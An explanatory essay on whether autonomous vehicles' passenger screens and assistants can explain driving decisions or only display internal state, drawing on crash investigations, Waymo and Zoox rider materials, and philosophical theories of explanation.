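# Whether autonomous vehicles can give reasons for their decisions or only display their internal state

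## How a driving system decides, and what it can tell a passenger

In an autonomous vehicle, software takes in data from cameras and other sensors, chooses a path, and controls the steering and brakes. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project and now runs driverless taxis, reports more than 200 million miles without a human driver in its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Passengers have nobody to ask when the car does something odd. A screen can show them what the sensors detect and which path the car will take. Whether the car could also give them a reason, in the sense that a taxi driver does, is a harder question, as much about philosophy as engineering.

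Upol Ehsan, who studies how people interact with AI at the Georgia Institute of Technology, ran into the question as a passenger. According to MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020), Ehsan once took a test ride in an Uber self-driving car that had a "pacifier" screen for nervous riders. It showed the road from the car's point of view, with hazards in orange and red and safe zones in blue. Ehsan took the intended message to be that this was why the car was doing what it was doing. The alien-looking street only made the ride feel stranger, and Ehsan began to wonder what it would be like if the car could really explain itself. (With a colleague, Mark Riedl, Ehsan went on to build software that puts a game-playing program's moves into words.)

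A reporter who rode in Uber's test car for MIT Technology Review (2016) saw a similar picture: an aqua-blue road, buildings and other vehicles in red, yellow and green, and pedestrians ringed with what looked like little lassos. The screen also showed how the car was steering and braking. A rider who sees a ringed pedestrian and feels the brakes will probably infer that the car is braking for the pedestrian, but that inference may be wrong. The ring means that the software has detected someone, and it would appear even if the car were braking for something else.

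A system's internal state is the data it holds while it runs. A state display is anything that shows that data to a person, as Uber's screen did.

### The stages of a driving system

Engineers have traditionally split driving into stages and written separate software for each, a design they call modular. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, lists five stages: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Uber's test car is a good example because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published a description of how the car's software worked after one struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018.

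The car in the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* sensed the road with one lidar (a device that measures distance with laser light), eight radars and ten cameras. These supplied distances, speeds and images. Perception turned them into a list of tracked objects, each with a position, a heading, a speed and a label: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist, or "other" for anything unknown. Prediction gave most labelled objects a goal and worked out several paths each might take. For an object labelled as a vehicle, the goal was normally to continue along its lane. The planner, the part that chooses what the car does next, then produced a trajectory, a path with speeds that the car could follow over the next few seconds. Control carried it out through the steering, throttle and brakes. Uber had capped how hard the software could brake.

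The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the software labelled her a vehicle. Over the next few seconds the label switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other", and then to "bicycle". Each time it changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions and usually predicted that it would stay where it was. The planner had a trajectory that passed her on the right 1.5 seconds before the impact. Three tenths of a second later that trajectory no longer worked, and avoiding her would have taken harder braking than the cap allowed. The software then held back its planned braking for one second. Uber had built in the delay to keep an immature system from braking violently for hazards that did not exist.

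The car did not brake because of the changing labels, the discarded history and the one-second delay. A perfect display of its internal state at that moment would have shown a bicycle in its path and no braking, but not the rule that connected them. Uber's engineers knew that the rule was meant to avoid false alarms, but the car's internal state did not include that purpose. The NTSB could reconstruct all this because the stages were separate and the engineers had given the data passed between them names like "bicycle". Even in a modular car, those names record little of the scene. Kapse notes that perception software typically passes on only a box and a class label for each object.

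### What changes when one network does the driving

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi instead build "end-to-end" neural networks that turn raw sensor data into steering commands, as Axios reported in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). A neural network is a program that learns its behaviour from examples, whereas older software followed rules that somebody wrote. In a post translated in Wallstreetcn's *Tesla's AI Head Reveals for the First Time the Methodology Behind FSD* (2025), Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, estimates that the network has to reduce about two billion input tokens (small pieces of data, such as a patch of five by five pixels) to two, the next steering command and the next acceleration command. Between input and output, the network's units pass one another numbers called activations, to which nobody assigned a meaning.

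Developers accept this because hand-picked categories leave out too much information. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes how programmers once chose what to record about each vehicle, perhaps its type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. A trained network can instead learn to describe each object with a long list of numbers that captures whatever helps with driving, possibly including the position of a pedestrian's head and arms. Elluswamy conceded that the modular approach was "so much easier to debug", but Tesla found it too difficult to write human values as code.

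The label "end-to-end" can mislead, because a system described that way can still have plenty of readable structure. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies it to any system whose learned parts are trained together towards the final driving behaviour. The paper separates intermediate results that developers use only in training from those that remain visible while the car drives. Only the second kind could reach a passenger's screen. A trajectory is also much easier to check than a bare steering command, because software or a person can compare it with the road edge and the positions of other cars.

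Waymo trains its model end to end, but the parts of the model exchange objects, semantic attributes and elements of the road map as well as learned lists of numbers, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, also lists "rationales" among the model's intermediate contents. A separate validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law. Waymo defends this design by arguing that it is hard to understand how a pure end-to-end system makes its decisions. Waymo has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells a rival product, but Elluswamy also grants that such a network can be difficult to debug. Elluswamy responds that the network can produce readable results along with the driving commands.

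That answer is weaker than it looks. If a network outputs both a steering command and a readable list of objects, the steering may have depended on the list or on activations the list leaves out, and reading the list doesn't show which. In a car with a validation layer, a sudden stop might come from the planner or from the check on the planner.

### A car brakes on an empty road

Suppose a passenger is riding in a driverless taxi at 40 mph on a straight, dry road. The passenger sees nothing ahead and nobody at the kerb. The car brakes hard, slows to walking pace, and then drives on.

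Something close to this happens to real cars. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), spent more than four years investigating complaints of "phantom braking" in about 695,000 Teslas with their driver-assistance systems switched on. In the typical complaint, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), a car at highway speed lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds with no vehicle ahead in the lane, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. The agency identified no collisions and closed the inquiry in June 2026, but said that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists. Some of Tesla's data lined up with its switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone, which may reveal something about the fleet as a whole, but a driver can't learn from it why the car braked on a particular stretch of road.

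In the taxi, the sensors may have picked up a child behind a parked van. Or the perception software may have labelled a shadow as a pedestrian, or the prediction software may have given a distant cyclist a path across the road. Perhaps the planner proposed a swerve and the validation layer rejected it. All of these feel the same from the back seat. The car's makers could offer the passenger several quite different things:

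| What the passenger gets | In the braking case | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data | Camera images and a cloud of lidar points | Which of the readings mattered |
| Labelled objects | A box marked "pedestrian" by the kerb | Whether the car braked because of that box |
| The planned path | A line on the road that stops 15 metres ahead | Why the planner chose it |
| A sentence naming a cause | "The software labelled a shadow as a pedestrian, and that set off the brakes." | Whether anything counted in favour of braking |
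| A sentence naming a reason | "The car braked to avoid hitting a pedestrian." | Whether there was a pedestrian, and whether avoiding one played any part in the decision |
| A justification | "Braking was right, because a needless stop does less harm than hitting someone." | Whether the system weighed any such thing |

Sensor data, labelled objects and the planned path are all internal state. A screen can show them with complete accuracy and still not tell the passenger why the car acted as it did. The sentence naming a cause does offer an explanation, which answers a why-question by identifying what the event depended on. One can test it, at least in principle, by removing the pedestrian label and checking whether the car still brakes. If it does, the sentence is wrong, however sensible it sounds. An explanation is faithful if it cites what the decision really depended on. It is plausible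 if it sounds right to the listener, which is all the passenger in the taxi can judge.

A cause need not be a reason. If a loose connector cut off a sensor and made the car brake, the connector would explain the stop, but nobody would call it the car's reason for stopping. Philosophers also distinguish a normative reason, which really counts in favour of an action, from a motivating reason, the consideration on which someone acted. A driver who brakes after mistaking a shadow for a pedestrian has no pedestrian to brake for, but "I thought someone was there" still truly explains why the driver braked. It is much less clear that a label in a perception module can be a motivating reason in the way the driver's belief is.

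Work on explainable driving often doesn't clearly separate giving reasons from displaying internal state. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) counts as an explanation anything understandable, in words or pictures, that is offered as all or part of the reason why something happened. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a draft engineering standard that defines explainability as the extent to which non-experts have access to a system's "internal state and decision-making processes". By that definition, a clear enough picture of labelled boxes would make a car somewhat explainable. The draft's definition of transparency is stricter, requiring honest information relevant to the causes of the behaviour, in a form the recipient finds meaningful.

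### Who is asking

That person might be a passenger, a term Omeiza and colleagues use for someone with no responsibility for any of the driving. The passenger in the taxi may be able to end the ride but cannot use the brakes, and mostly wants to know whether something is wrong and whether it will happen again. The drivers who complained about their Teslas, by contrast, typically pressed the accelerator to override the braking.

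A safety driver, a trained person who can take over the driving in a test vehicle, has to decide almost at once whether to do so. Uber relied on its safety driver in Tempe to step in during emergencies. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause of the crash as her failure to monitor the road because her phone was distracting her. The car's warning sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for any explanation to help.

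Engineers have more time and can run the event again. After the Tempe crash, Uber fed the recorded sensor data into a later version of its software and reported that this version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. Investigators need a second-by-second record of what happened. A statement such as "the lidar classification alternated between vehicle and other" is valuable to them, though nearly useless to a passenger. Investigators also look beyond the software, and in Tempe they blamed Uber's weak oversight of its safety drivers as well.

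The draft standard that Winfield and colleagues describe sets separate levels of transparency for users, the wider public, safety certifiers, accident investigators and lawyers. However, *Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024), a review of the field, found that only 67 of 135 papers specified whom their explanations were for. Experiments also tend to put people in only one of these roles, and a display that helps a safety driver anticipate a stop may not help a passenger who cannot intervene.

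Whether an autonomous car can give a passenger its reasons depends on whether anything in the system counts as a reason, and whether the system can convey it accurately in terms the passenger understands. Either condition could hold without the other. A language model could attach "to avoid a pedestrian" to every sudden stop, even if nothing in the car corresponded to those words. A system can also hold a lot of information that bears on its decisions without conveying any of it to the people inside. In Tempe, the tablet on the car's centre console was showing a navigation map while the software switched between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle".

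## Screens that show what the car detects

If the tablet in the Tempe car had shown the software's changing labels instead of a map, anyone watching it could at least have seen that something was wrong. How much a person can learn from a screen depends partly on what the software or a designer has done to the data before displaying it.

A screen or voice counts as a state display only if its output would have been different had the car's internal data been different. A box drawn around a pedestrian meets this condition, and so does an arrival time based on the planned route. A recorded voice that assures every rider that the car is safe does not, because the words would be the same whatever the software had detected.

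### From sensor points to status lines

A cloud of sensor points is the least processed kind of display, and Waymo has used one to show pedestrians and cyclists. In *Trusting Driverless Cars*, a Google Design interview from the first months of Waymo's paid service in Arizona, Waymo's design lead Ryan Powell explained that the passenger screen drew them from the lidar's laser points. Riders liked seeing the arms and legs move. The designers tried the same thing with nearby cars, but laser light reflects only off the side of a vehicle that faces the sensor, so the cars looked half-drawn. The team worried that this would make riders doubt the technology and switched to flat blue rectangles. The rectangles show the lidar's measurements less accurately, but they probably better represent the software's conclusion that a whole car was there.

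A labelled box involves more interpretation, because the perception software has to decide what the object is. Waymo (2020) published an onboard view of a junction in Mountain View, California, with vehicles in green and purple boxes, pedestrians in yellow and cyclists in red. Boxes like these don't show how close the software came to choosing a different label. A designer could print a probability beside each box, such as 60% for "pedestrian", to show that the software was unsure. But the viewer still wouldn't know how the planner uses that number, since one planner might brake for anything above 20% and another might wait for 80%.

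The planner takes the boxes as input and produces the planned path. Waymo's screen showed this path as a green line on the road. A rider who sees the line end just before a crosswalk knows the car is about to stop, which may be enough to reassure a nervous passenger.

A car driven by a single network may have no boxes to draw. Engineers can instead make a heat map by colouring the camera image according to how much each part mattered to the output. The network takes in every pixel, so the map does not show where it "looked", as people often say. The colours depend on which calculation the engineers choose. One option is the gradient. If *y* is the braking command and *x* is the brightness of a pixel, the pixel's score is |∂*y*/∂*x*|, the rate at which the command changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. Another is occlusion, in which engineers cover a patch of the image in grey,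 run the network again, and score the patch by how much the braking command changed. Some engineers use attention weights, numbers in certain networks that set how much each region contributes to the next stage of the calculation. A region with a large weight can hardly affect the braking if later stages discard what it contributed.

Unlike detection boxes, gradients and occlusion measure a kind of dependence between the car's decision and the image. However, they measure it for regions of the image, while passengers want to know about things on the road. A bright patch over someone on a crosswalk could be due to the person, the painted stripes or a shadow. Occlusion also fails when either of two things would be enough to cause the decision. If two people are crossing and the car would brake for either one, covering one at a time doesn't change the decision, so both get a score of zero.

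A status line puts the connection between what the car detects and what it does into words. Korosec (2017), in *Here's the First Look Inside Waymo's Self-Driving Minivans*, reported that when a minivan stopped because a pedestrian was about to cross, riders would see the message "yielding to pedestrians" and might notice the crosswalk light up on the screen. Powell said such messages let riders know "exactly why the car has stopped". They at least have the form of an explanation. The message implies that the stop depended on the pedestrian, because a car that stops only for a red light isn't yielding to a pedestrian.

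A display begins to explain the car's behavior when it connects what the car did to something in the scene. Whether the explanation is faithful depends on how the software chooses the message. The planner could record which object made it stop, and the screen could show that record. Or a separate rule could display "yielding to pedestrians" whenever the car is stationary and somebody is on the crosswalk ahead. The passenger would see the same words either way, but at a red light the separate rule would attribute the stop to the pedestrian even though the car would have stopped anyway. Neither Korosec nor Powell described which method Waymo used.

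Designers can also show things the car isn't doing. Korosec reported that as the minivan got ready to turn right, the view on the screen moved left to signal that the car was looking for oncoming traffic. A human driver would turn to look, but Waymo's sensors already covered every direction, so the car didn't have to shift its view.

### What riders could see in 2026

Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to the California regulator that licenses its taxi service, lists what the cars' screens show during a trip: the arrival time, destination details, and instructions if something interrupts the ride. Riders could also open a route map and "CarView", a 3D picture of what the car perceives. *Waymo Is Working on a Gemini AI Assistant. Here's the System Prompt*, by the researcher Jane Manchun Wong, reproduces the instructions for an unreleased voice assistant, which mention CarView.

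Waymo has since made it easier for riders to see less on the screens. Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026) announced in May that the first public riders would soon travel in the Ojai, a van-like vehicle with three large screens. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) introduced a new interface in July. When someone rides alone, one screen has full controls, while the other two may show a simplified trip status or a media player. A setting called Calm Mode dims the screen and leaves only "very minimal trip info". For riders who want more information, Waymo's *Accessibility features* page describes three levels of spoken announcements, up to a "full narration". Waymo's website also describes a trip by a rider named David, who was impressed that the screen showed nearby cyclists and that audio cues announced when the car was taking an alternate route.

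Tesla's *Cybercab Rider Guide* (September 2026) describes a touchscreen with trip progress, arrival time, climate controls and a menu of music, games and other media that appears when the trip begins. The guide doesn't mention a picture of detected objects, but the screen may still have one. Tesla's *Robotaxi* support page lists following the trip's progress and asking for support as examples of the "critical ride information" available to riders.

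Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) reported that Zoox, which Amazon owns, began charging passengers in Las Vegas in August. A Zoox brochure (2025) promises that riders can check their arrival time, location and route whenever they like. The latest cabin "does not demand a rider's attention", according to a description quoted in Autonomous Vehicle International.

Zoox's *Rider Manual* (2025) shows more clearly what a rider learns when something unusual happens. An indicator on the screen lights up whenever the hazard lights are flashing. According to the manual, this can happen in many situations, such as pulling over for an emergency vehicle, and riders don't need to do anything. The seat belt may also tighten for up to 20 seconds when the crash-avoidance system activates. Both signals are accurate, but a rider can't learn from either one what triggered it. If the car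 stops unexpectedly, Zoox asks riders on one page of the manual to stay buckled and wait for the car to drive on or for Zoox Support to contact them, and on another page to contact Support immediately.

All three companies give riders a way to reach a human. Waymo's support agents can see live information about the trip and typically answer calls within 60 seconds, but they may not already know the reason for the car's behavior. According to Waymo's filing, when something interrupts a trip, remote staff use camera feeds and other signals to work out "possible reasons" for it. Staff can also choose to play messages to people outside through the car's speakers, including "I'm planning to move but need more space," in which "I" refers to the car.

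### An assistant with no driving data

The new Ojai interface came with a voice assistant built on Gemini, Google's language model. Riders can ask it to change the temperature, find a coffee shop or request that the car pull over. *Waymo adds Gemini for all riders and reveals custom 5nm chip* (Alvarez, 2026) reported in late August that it was available to everyone riding in an Ojai. Waymo says that Gemini runs independently of the driving system, which it calls the Waymo Driver, and "does not have access to real-time driving data". Google's *Waymo is bringing Gemini into its custom Ojai vehicles* (2026) also describes the two as entirely independent. So if a rider asks why the car just braked, the assistant has no record of the event and could at best list the sorts of things that make such cars brake.

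The instructions Wong published were for a prototype. Wong found them in the code of Waymo's mobile app, and Dataconomy (2025) covered the discovery that December. They run to more than 1,200 lines and form a system prompt, the text a company gives a language model before any conversation starts. One rule forbade the assistant to explain, confirm, deny or comment on anything the Waymo Driver was doing in real time. If a rider asked, it had to decline politely and give a general statement, such as "The Waymo Driver is designed with safety as its top priority." It had to direct riders with complaints about a ride to the app's feedback page.

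Waymo had not released this assistant, and a spokesperson told TechCrunch that the features its team was trying out "may or may not come to our rider experience". Waymo has since released a version that accepts a spoken request to pull over, whereas the prototype had to direct riders who wanted to stop to a button on the screen. Waymo may also have changed the rule about driving questions.

There are good reasons to keep a chatbot away from such questions. A language model asked why the car braked will probably give a fluent answer, but without driving data that answer is a guess. The prototype's instructions addressed a similar problem by requiring the assistant to admit when it couldn't find the trip data a rider wanted, and not invent an answer. Liability is probably a consideration too. If an assistant said after a collision that the car had failed to notice a cyclist, a lawyer could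 quote the statement in court whether or not it was true. The prototype's ban on comment also covered accidents and news reports, and the prompt specified that the assistant was not a spokesperson for the driving system's performance.

Waymo could address the worry about invented answers without cutting the assistant off from all driving data. It could let the assistant read a record of the driving but not control the car, much as a passenger screen displays detected objects without steering. If the assistant could read "yielding to pedestrians" from a status line, it wouldn't have to guess, although its answer would be only as faithful as the status line. The liability problem would remain, since a true statement about a mistake may hurt a company more in court than a false one.

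Keeping the assistant separate from the driving system leaves riders' real questions unanswered. The assistant could say "Designed with safety as its top priority" after a perfect stop or after a crash, so the reply doesn't display the car's state. The prototype's script for nervous riders is more troubling. If a rider said "That seems close", the script suggested replying that the Waymo Driver sees all around the vehicle and is designed to keep a safe distance from everything it sees. This describes the design, but a frightened passenger will probably take it to be about the truck in the next lane, which the assistant has no data on.

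### Through the cones on Highway 101

In May 2026, Elliot Slade was about five minutes into a Waymo ride back to San Francisco along Highway 101 when the car came to a construction zone. According to Slade in ABC7's *California passenger stuck inside self-driving Waymo car through construction zone* (2026), the car first tried to merge into other lanes, then drove through the cones and "sped up straight away". A highway patrol car chased it, with someone shouting "Stop Waymo." The car eventually left the construction zone and took an exit into a residential neighbourhood. Slade and his fiancé feared for their lives.

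ABC7 doesn't report what the screen showed or whether anyone from Waymo spoke to the couple during the ride. In the report, the only words Slade recalls from outside the car are the shouts from the patrol car. Slade says of the moment, "We're like- what the heck is going on?"

Waymo's minivans drew construction cones on the passenger screen in 2017. If Slade's screen did the same, Slade could have ruled out that the car had failed to detect them, but the display wouldn't have explained why the car drove through. The software might have misjudged which side of the cones was open, or found no gap in the next lane and treated the closed lane as the best option left. A screen without cones wouldn't have proved that the car missed them either, because designers deliberately leave some things out. The 2017 minivans, for example, showed trees and buildings only about every five seconds.

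The later explanations were about the fleet. Waymo recalled the software in almost 4,000 cars, said it had identified areas for improvement in construction zones, and restricted freeway trips while it worked on these. Records showed seven cases on Bay Area roads in one day. Slade's car probably had a problem that many others shared, but this evidence doesn't establish what the car detected that night or what the planner did with that information.

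### Why presence does not show dependence

The difficulty with the cones applies to any screen that shows only what the car has detected. The argument goes like this:

1. An explanation of an action identifies what the action depended on.
2. A display of detected objects shows what was present.
3. The fact that something was present does not show that the action depended on it.

It follows that a display of detected objects is not, on its own, an explanation.

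Two taxis that brake for different reasons could show identical screens if the screens display only detected objects and the planned path. Both could brake at the same place, where a woman is standing on the pavement, and both could detect her and draw her on the screen. In the first taxi, the software predicts that she will step into the road, so the planner brakes. In the second, the software predicts that she will stay where she is, and she does not affect the plan. That taxi brakes because a radar has briefly failed and a safety check has rejected the planned trajectory. Without her, the first taxi would drive on and the second would still brake. An engineer can test this by deleting her from the recorded data and replaying the event, but a passenger has only the screen.

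The second premise is true of labelled boxes but not of every state display, because a system's internal state can include what its decisions depend on. If the planner records which object made it slow the car, and the screen highlights that object, the highlighting both displays internal state and explains the braking. So the argument doesn't show that explanations have to be sentences, and some sentences, such as "pedestrian detected", aren't explanations.

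A defender of simple screens might reply that people routinely infer causes from what they see. A regular rider has watched these cars stop when there is a figure on the crosswalk and carry on when there isn't, which amounts to an informal experiment. If the green line showing the planned path bends round a cyclist and then straightens, it would be unreasonable to doubt that the car is steering round the cyclist.

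This reply seems right for ordinary manoeuvres. But the viewer supplies the explanation, as a doctor does when reading an X-ray, and the viewer's experience is least useful when something unusual happens. A passenger whose car brakes hard on an empty road may never have seen it do that. Regular riders can also learn the wrong lesson from ordinary trips. Pedestrians tend to cross at crosswalks, so a rider could watch hundreds of stops without finding out whether the car would have slowed for an empty crosswalk.

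### How people read displays

The reply also assumes that trained viewers draw the right conclusions, but one study casts doubt on that. In the study, which MIT Technology Review described in January 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues gave eleven AI professionals at Microsoft two popular tools that use charts to show what a model has picked up on in training. The participants used a model trained on income data from the 1994 US census for tasks like those data scientists do routinely. The charts sometimes helped them spot missing values. More often, people misread the charts or trusted them too much, and some couldn't describe what the charts showed. This happened even when the researchers had manipulated the output so that the explanations made no sense. A follow-up survey of about 200 machine-learning professionals found similar confusion. Kaur was particularly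 surprised that people made up stories to explain oddities in the data.

The Microsoft study had only eleven participants, and charts about income differ greatly from a moving picture of a street. A passenger can also easily check the screen by looking out of the window, while the Microsoft participants had no such check. But looking out only tells the passenger whether there is a pedestrian, not whether the car braked for one, so a passenger could make up the same kind of story about a ringed figure on the screen.

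More detail may not fix this. In a 2018 study of non-experts, Wortman Vaughan found that making a model transparent could make its mistakes harder to detect and correct, apparently because it gave people too much information. Even an inaccurate explanation can be of some use, though. Mark Riedl, Ehsan's colleague, remembers watching the Go program AlphaGo play the champion Lee Sedol while commentators described what the program was seeing and thinking. "That wasn't how AlphaGo worked," Riedl said, but the commentary still seemed essential for following the game. A passenger deciding whether to press "Pull over" has more at stake than a Go spectator if the explanation is wrong.

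*Explainable Automation*, an interview study published in September 2020, showed 56 people videos filmed from the viewpoint of an automated car. They rated their trust in the car in each situation and picked the objects that a display should highlight so that they could trust the car and understand its actions. The less they trusted the car in a situation, the more feedback they wanted. These are the preferences of people watching videos in safety, and they don't show that highlighting the objects would have helped them understand the car's actions.

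Reassuring riders can also conflict with calibrated trust, which should fall when the car is performing badly. Waymo replaced the half-drawn cars on its screens partly because they might have made riders doubt the system. The change was sensible if riders were mistaking normal lidar readings for errors. But a designer who removed everything that made riders uneasy would eventually remove signs of real problems.

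The 2020 study recommended displays that adapt to the person and the situation. Calm Mode, by contrast, is a setting for moments when a rider wants less information. If the car brakes hard for no visible reason while Calm Mode is on, the rider will probably want more detail, but whatever triggered the braking may have left the screen by the time they turn the detail back on.

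## What makes an answer an explanation

A bird guide can describe a species with perfect accuracy without explaining anything about it, such as why it behaves as it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives this example, and every account of explanation it covers would class the guide as "merely descriptive". The accounts disagree about what the guide lacks. A taxi screen showing labelled boxes is much like a bird guide, so they also disagree about what a carmaker would have to add for it to explain the car's decisions.

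To compare the accounts, suppose the taxi braked suddenly on the empty road because its perception software labelled a tree's shadow across the lane as a pedestrian. The car was 32 metres away at that moment and doing 40 mph, about 18 metres per second. Its planner brakes for anything in the lane with that label and aims to stop five metres short. Once the car had slowed to walking pace, the cameras had a better view, so the software dropped the label and the car drove on. The passenger noticed none of this and asks why the car braked.

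### Deriving the stop from laws

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) treats an explanation as an argument whose conclusion describes the event being explained. Its premises state general laws and the particular conditions that held at the time. The conclusion has to follow logically from the premises, the argument has to need the laws, and the premises have to be testable and true. For example, when someone plunges a thermometer into hot water, the mercury dips before it rises. Both movements follow from the laws of how glass and mercury expand and the fact that the heat reaches the glass first.

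They also held that an adequate explanation could have been used to predict the event if someone had known it beforehand. Everyday explanations often fall short of this. In one of their examples, a car turned over "because" a tyre blew out at high speed, but nobody could have predicted that the car would turn over from the blowout and the speed alone. The explanation "The software mistook a shadow for a pedestrian" is incomplete in the same way.

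Now suppose the taxi's maker supplies a complete version. The passenger gets a printout of the whole program, every weight in its networks (the numbers that training has fixed), and every sensor reading from the seconds before the stop. Call the program and its weights *w*, the readings *x*, and the resulting output *f*(*w*, *x*). The derivation goes:

1. The car's processor held *w* and received *x*.
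2. Any processor of this type that holds *w* and receives *x* outputs *f*(*w*, *x*).
3. *f*(*w*, *x*) is a command to brake at 6 metres per second squared.
4. So the processor output that command.

The second line is about a product, so some may doubt that it is a law. The maker could answer this by adding the physics of the chip, from which the second line follows, but that would only make the printout longer. The printout meets all four conditions, and anyone who had done the calculations quickly enough could have predicted the stop, yet the passenger learns nothing from it.

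A defender of Hempel might reply that the explanation is there on the page and a more patient reader could take it in. But an engineer who followed every step would be only slightly better off than the passenger, because the arithmetic treats readings from the shadow no differently from readings from a cloud. In *Making a Difference*, Lipton describes an ordinary car belching thick black smoke. God gives the owner a full derivation of the smoke, but this may not help with the repair, because many causes of the smoke also make the car run normally, and removing one of those might only stop the engine.

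A derivation can also rest on something that isn't a cause. In *Causal Explanation*, Lewis imagines a beer advert that could appear on one television only if a broadcast also put it on another. We can derive the second advert from the first, but neither causes the other. Similarly, a car's screen could draw a red ring whenever the software applies the label that triggers the brakes. The argument "the ring lit up, and whenever it lights up the car brakes, so the car braked" would then be valid and have true premises, even though the ring didn't cause the braking.

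### Causes, and how to test for them

Lewis rejects the idea that a proper explanation must be a complete argument. He holds that to explain an event is to give some information about its causal history. The history of a car crash might include an icy road, a bald tyre, a drunk driver, a blind corner and even the birth of the driver's grandmother, and nobody could recount all of it. Hempel had compared an incomplete explanation to a note saying that treasure is hidden somewhere, which is worthless until someone finds the treasure. Lewis replies that partial explanations are more like coins scattered across the seabed by a shipwreck, each of which is worth having.

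So the sentence about the shadow already explains the stop. Negative information also counts as explanation. A worried passenger who hears "There was no fault in the brakes" learns something about the causal history of the stop, even though the sentence names no cause.

Lewis would agree that the printout contains explanatory information, but he counts giving people more than they can handle, or giving it in a jumble, as one way to explain badly. Another is to be right by luck. If a chatbot with no driving data guessed correctly that the car had braked for a shadow, the passenger would have no good grounds for relying on the answer.

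This account needs a way to tell causes from things that merely accompany the effect, like the ring on the screen. Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, uses the idea of an experiment to do this. When atmospheric pressure falls, a barometer's reading drops and a storm follows. To find out whether the reading causes the storm, an experimenter could choose readings at random and hold the needle at each. The storms would come and go as before. Similarly, an engineer who switched on the red ring by hand would find that the car kept driving.

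Nailing down the needle is what Woodward calls an intervention. Suppose one wants to know whether *X* (the pedestrian label) explains *Y* (the braking). An intervention on *X* has to meet four conditions, which in slightly simplified form are:

- It changes *X*, and the change in *X* is entirely due to it.
- The generalisation under test implies that this change in *X* will change *Y*.
- It affects *Y*, if at all, only through *X*.
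- It is not correlated with other causes of *Y*, apart from those on the path that runs through *X*.

An engineer could replay the taxi's recorded data and delete the label just before it reached the planner, which would probably qualify. Painting over the shadow in the camera images would be a poor test of the label, because it might also change where the software places the edge of the lane and so affect the braking independently of the label.

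Woodward also drops Hempel's requirement that explanations cite laws. In his view, a generalisation can explain if it keeps holding when one intervenes, even if only within limits. Hitchcock and Woodward add that it may have exceptions, so long as the values it cites are at least approximately true of the case. "This taxi brakes for anything in its lane that it labels a pedestrian" is not a law of nature, and another company's car may behave differently, but it can explain what this taxi did.

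The printout also does well by this standard. For Woodward, causal information explains because it answers questions about what would have happened if things had been different. An engineer with the printout could alter any reading, run the program again and answer thousands of such questions, while the sentence about the shadow answers only a few. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High Level Explanation and the Interventionists Variables Problem*, argues that early versions of Woodward's theory seem unable to show that high-level explanations are ever better than fine-grained physical ones. His account shows what is wrong with citing the ring, but not why the passenger is better off with the sentence than with the printout.

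### Braking rather than what?

Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, argues that an explanation is an answer, and that what counts as an answer depends on the question. He rejects an assumption behind the printout, that enough true information about an event explains it. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may be about why Adam ate it and not somebody else, why he ate the apple and not another fruit, or why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" is a good answer only to the last of these. Van Fraassen calls the set of alternatives the contrast-class. An omniscient being with no particular interests would never ask a why-question, and despite all its information it would not have explanations in the sense that people do.

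Van Fraassen takes another example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson. After a death on the road, a doctor may give the cause as multiple haemorrhage, a barrister as the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder as a faulty brake block, and a town planner as tall shrubbery at the turning. Each expert holds fixed what another imagines changing, so their answers differ in more than emphasis. Explanations of the Tempe crash can differ in the same way. Investigators named the safety driver's inattention as the probable cause, while a programmer might point to the one-second delay in braking.

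In the taxi, the question "why did the car brake?" leaves out what the car could have done instead. Lipton calls this alternative the foil, and the answer needed depends on the foil. To stop from 18 metres per second within 27 metres, the car has to brake at 6 metres per second squared, according to the formula for stopping distance, *d* = *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the car's speed and *a* is its deceleration.

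| The passenger's question | A true answer | A true statement that doesn't answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Why brake rather than continue? | The software labelled a shadow in the lane as a pedestrian. | The car was doing 40 mph. |
| Why brake here rather than ten metres on? | With only 17 metres left it would have had to brake at about 9.5, close to the limit of its tyres. | The software labelled a shadow as a pedestrian. |
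| Why brake here rather than ten metres earlier? | The label had not appeared yet. | Braking any later would have been too violent. |
| Why brake hard rather than gently? | At a gentle 3, the car would have needed the label 59 metres away, and it got it at 32. | The planner brakes for pedestrians. |

The software mistook a shadow for a pedestrian, which explains why the car braked at all but not why it braked at that spot rather than ten metres on. It would have made the same mistake in both cases. A status line that showed "pedestrian detected" as the reason for every stop would therefore answer some passengers' questions but not others'.

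Philosophers disagree about how to pick out the information that fits a contrast. Lewis leaves out anything that would also have been part of the alternative's history. For example, he went to Melbourne rather than Oxford in 1979 because Monash University invited him. He liked places with good friends and plenty of trains, but that doesn't explain the choice, since it would equally have been a cause of a trip to Oxford.

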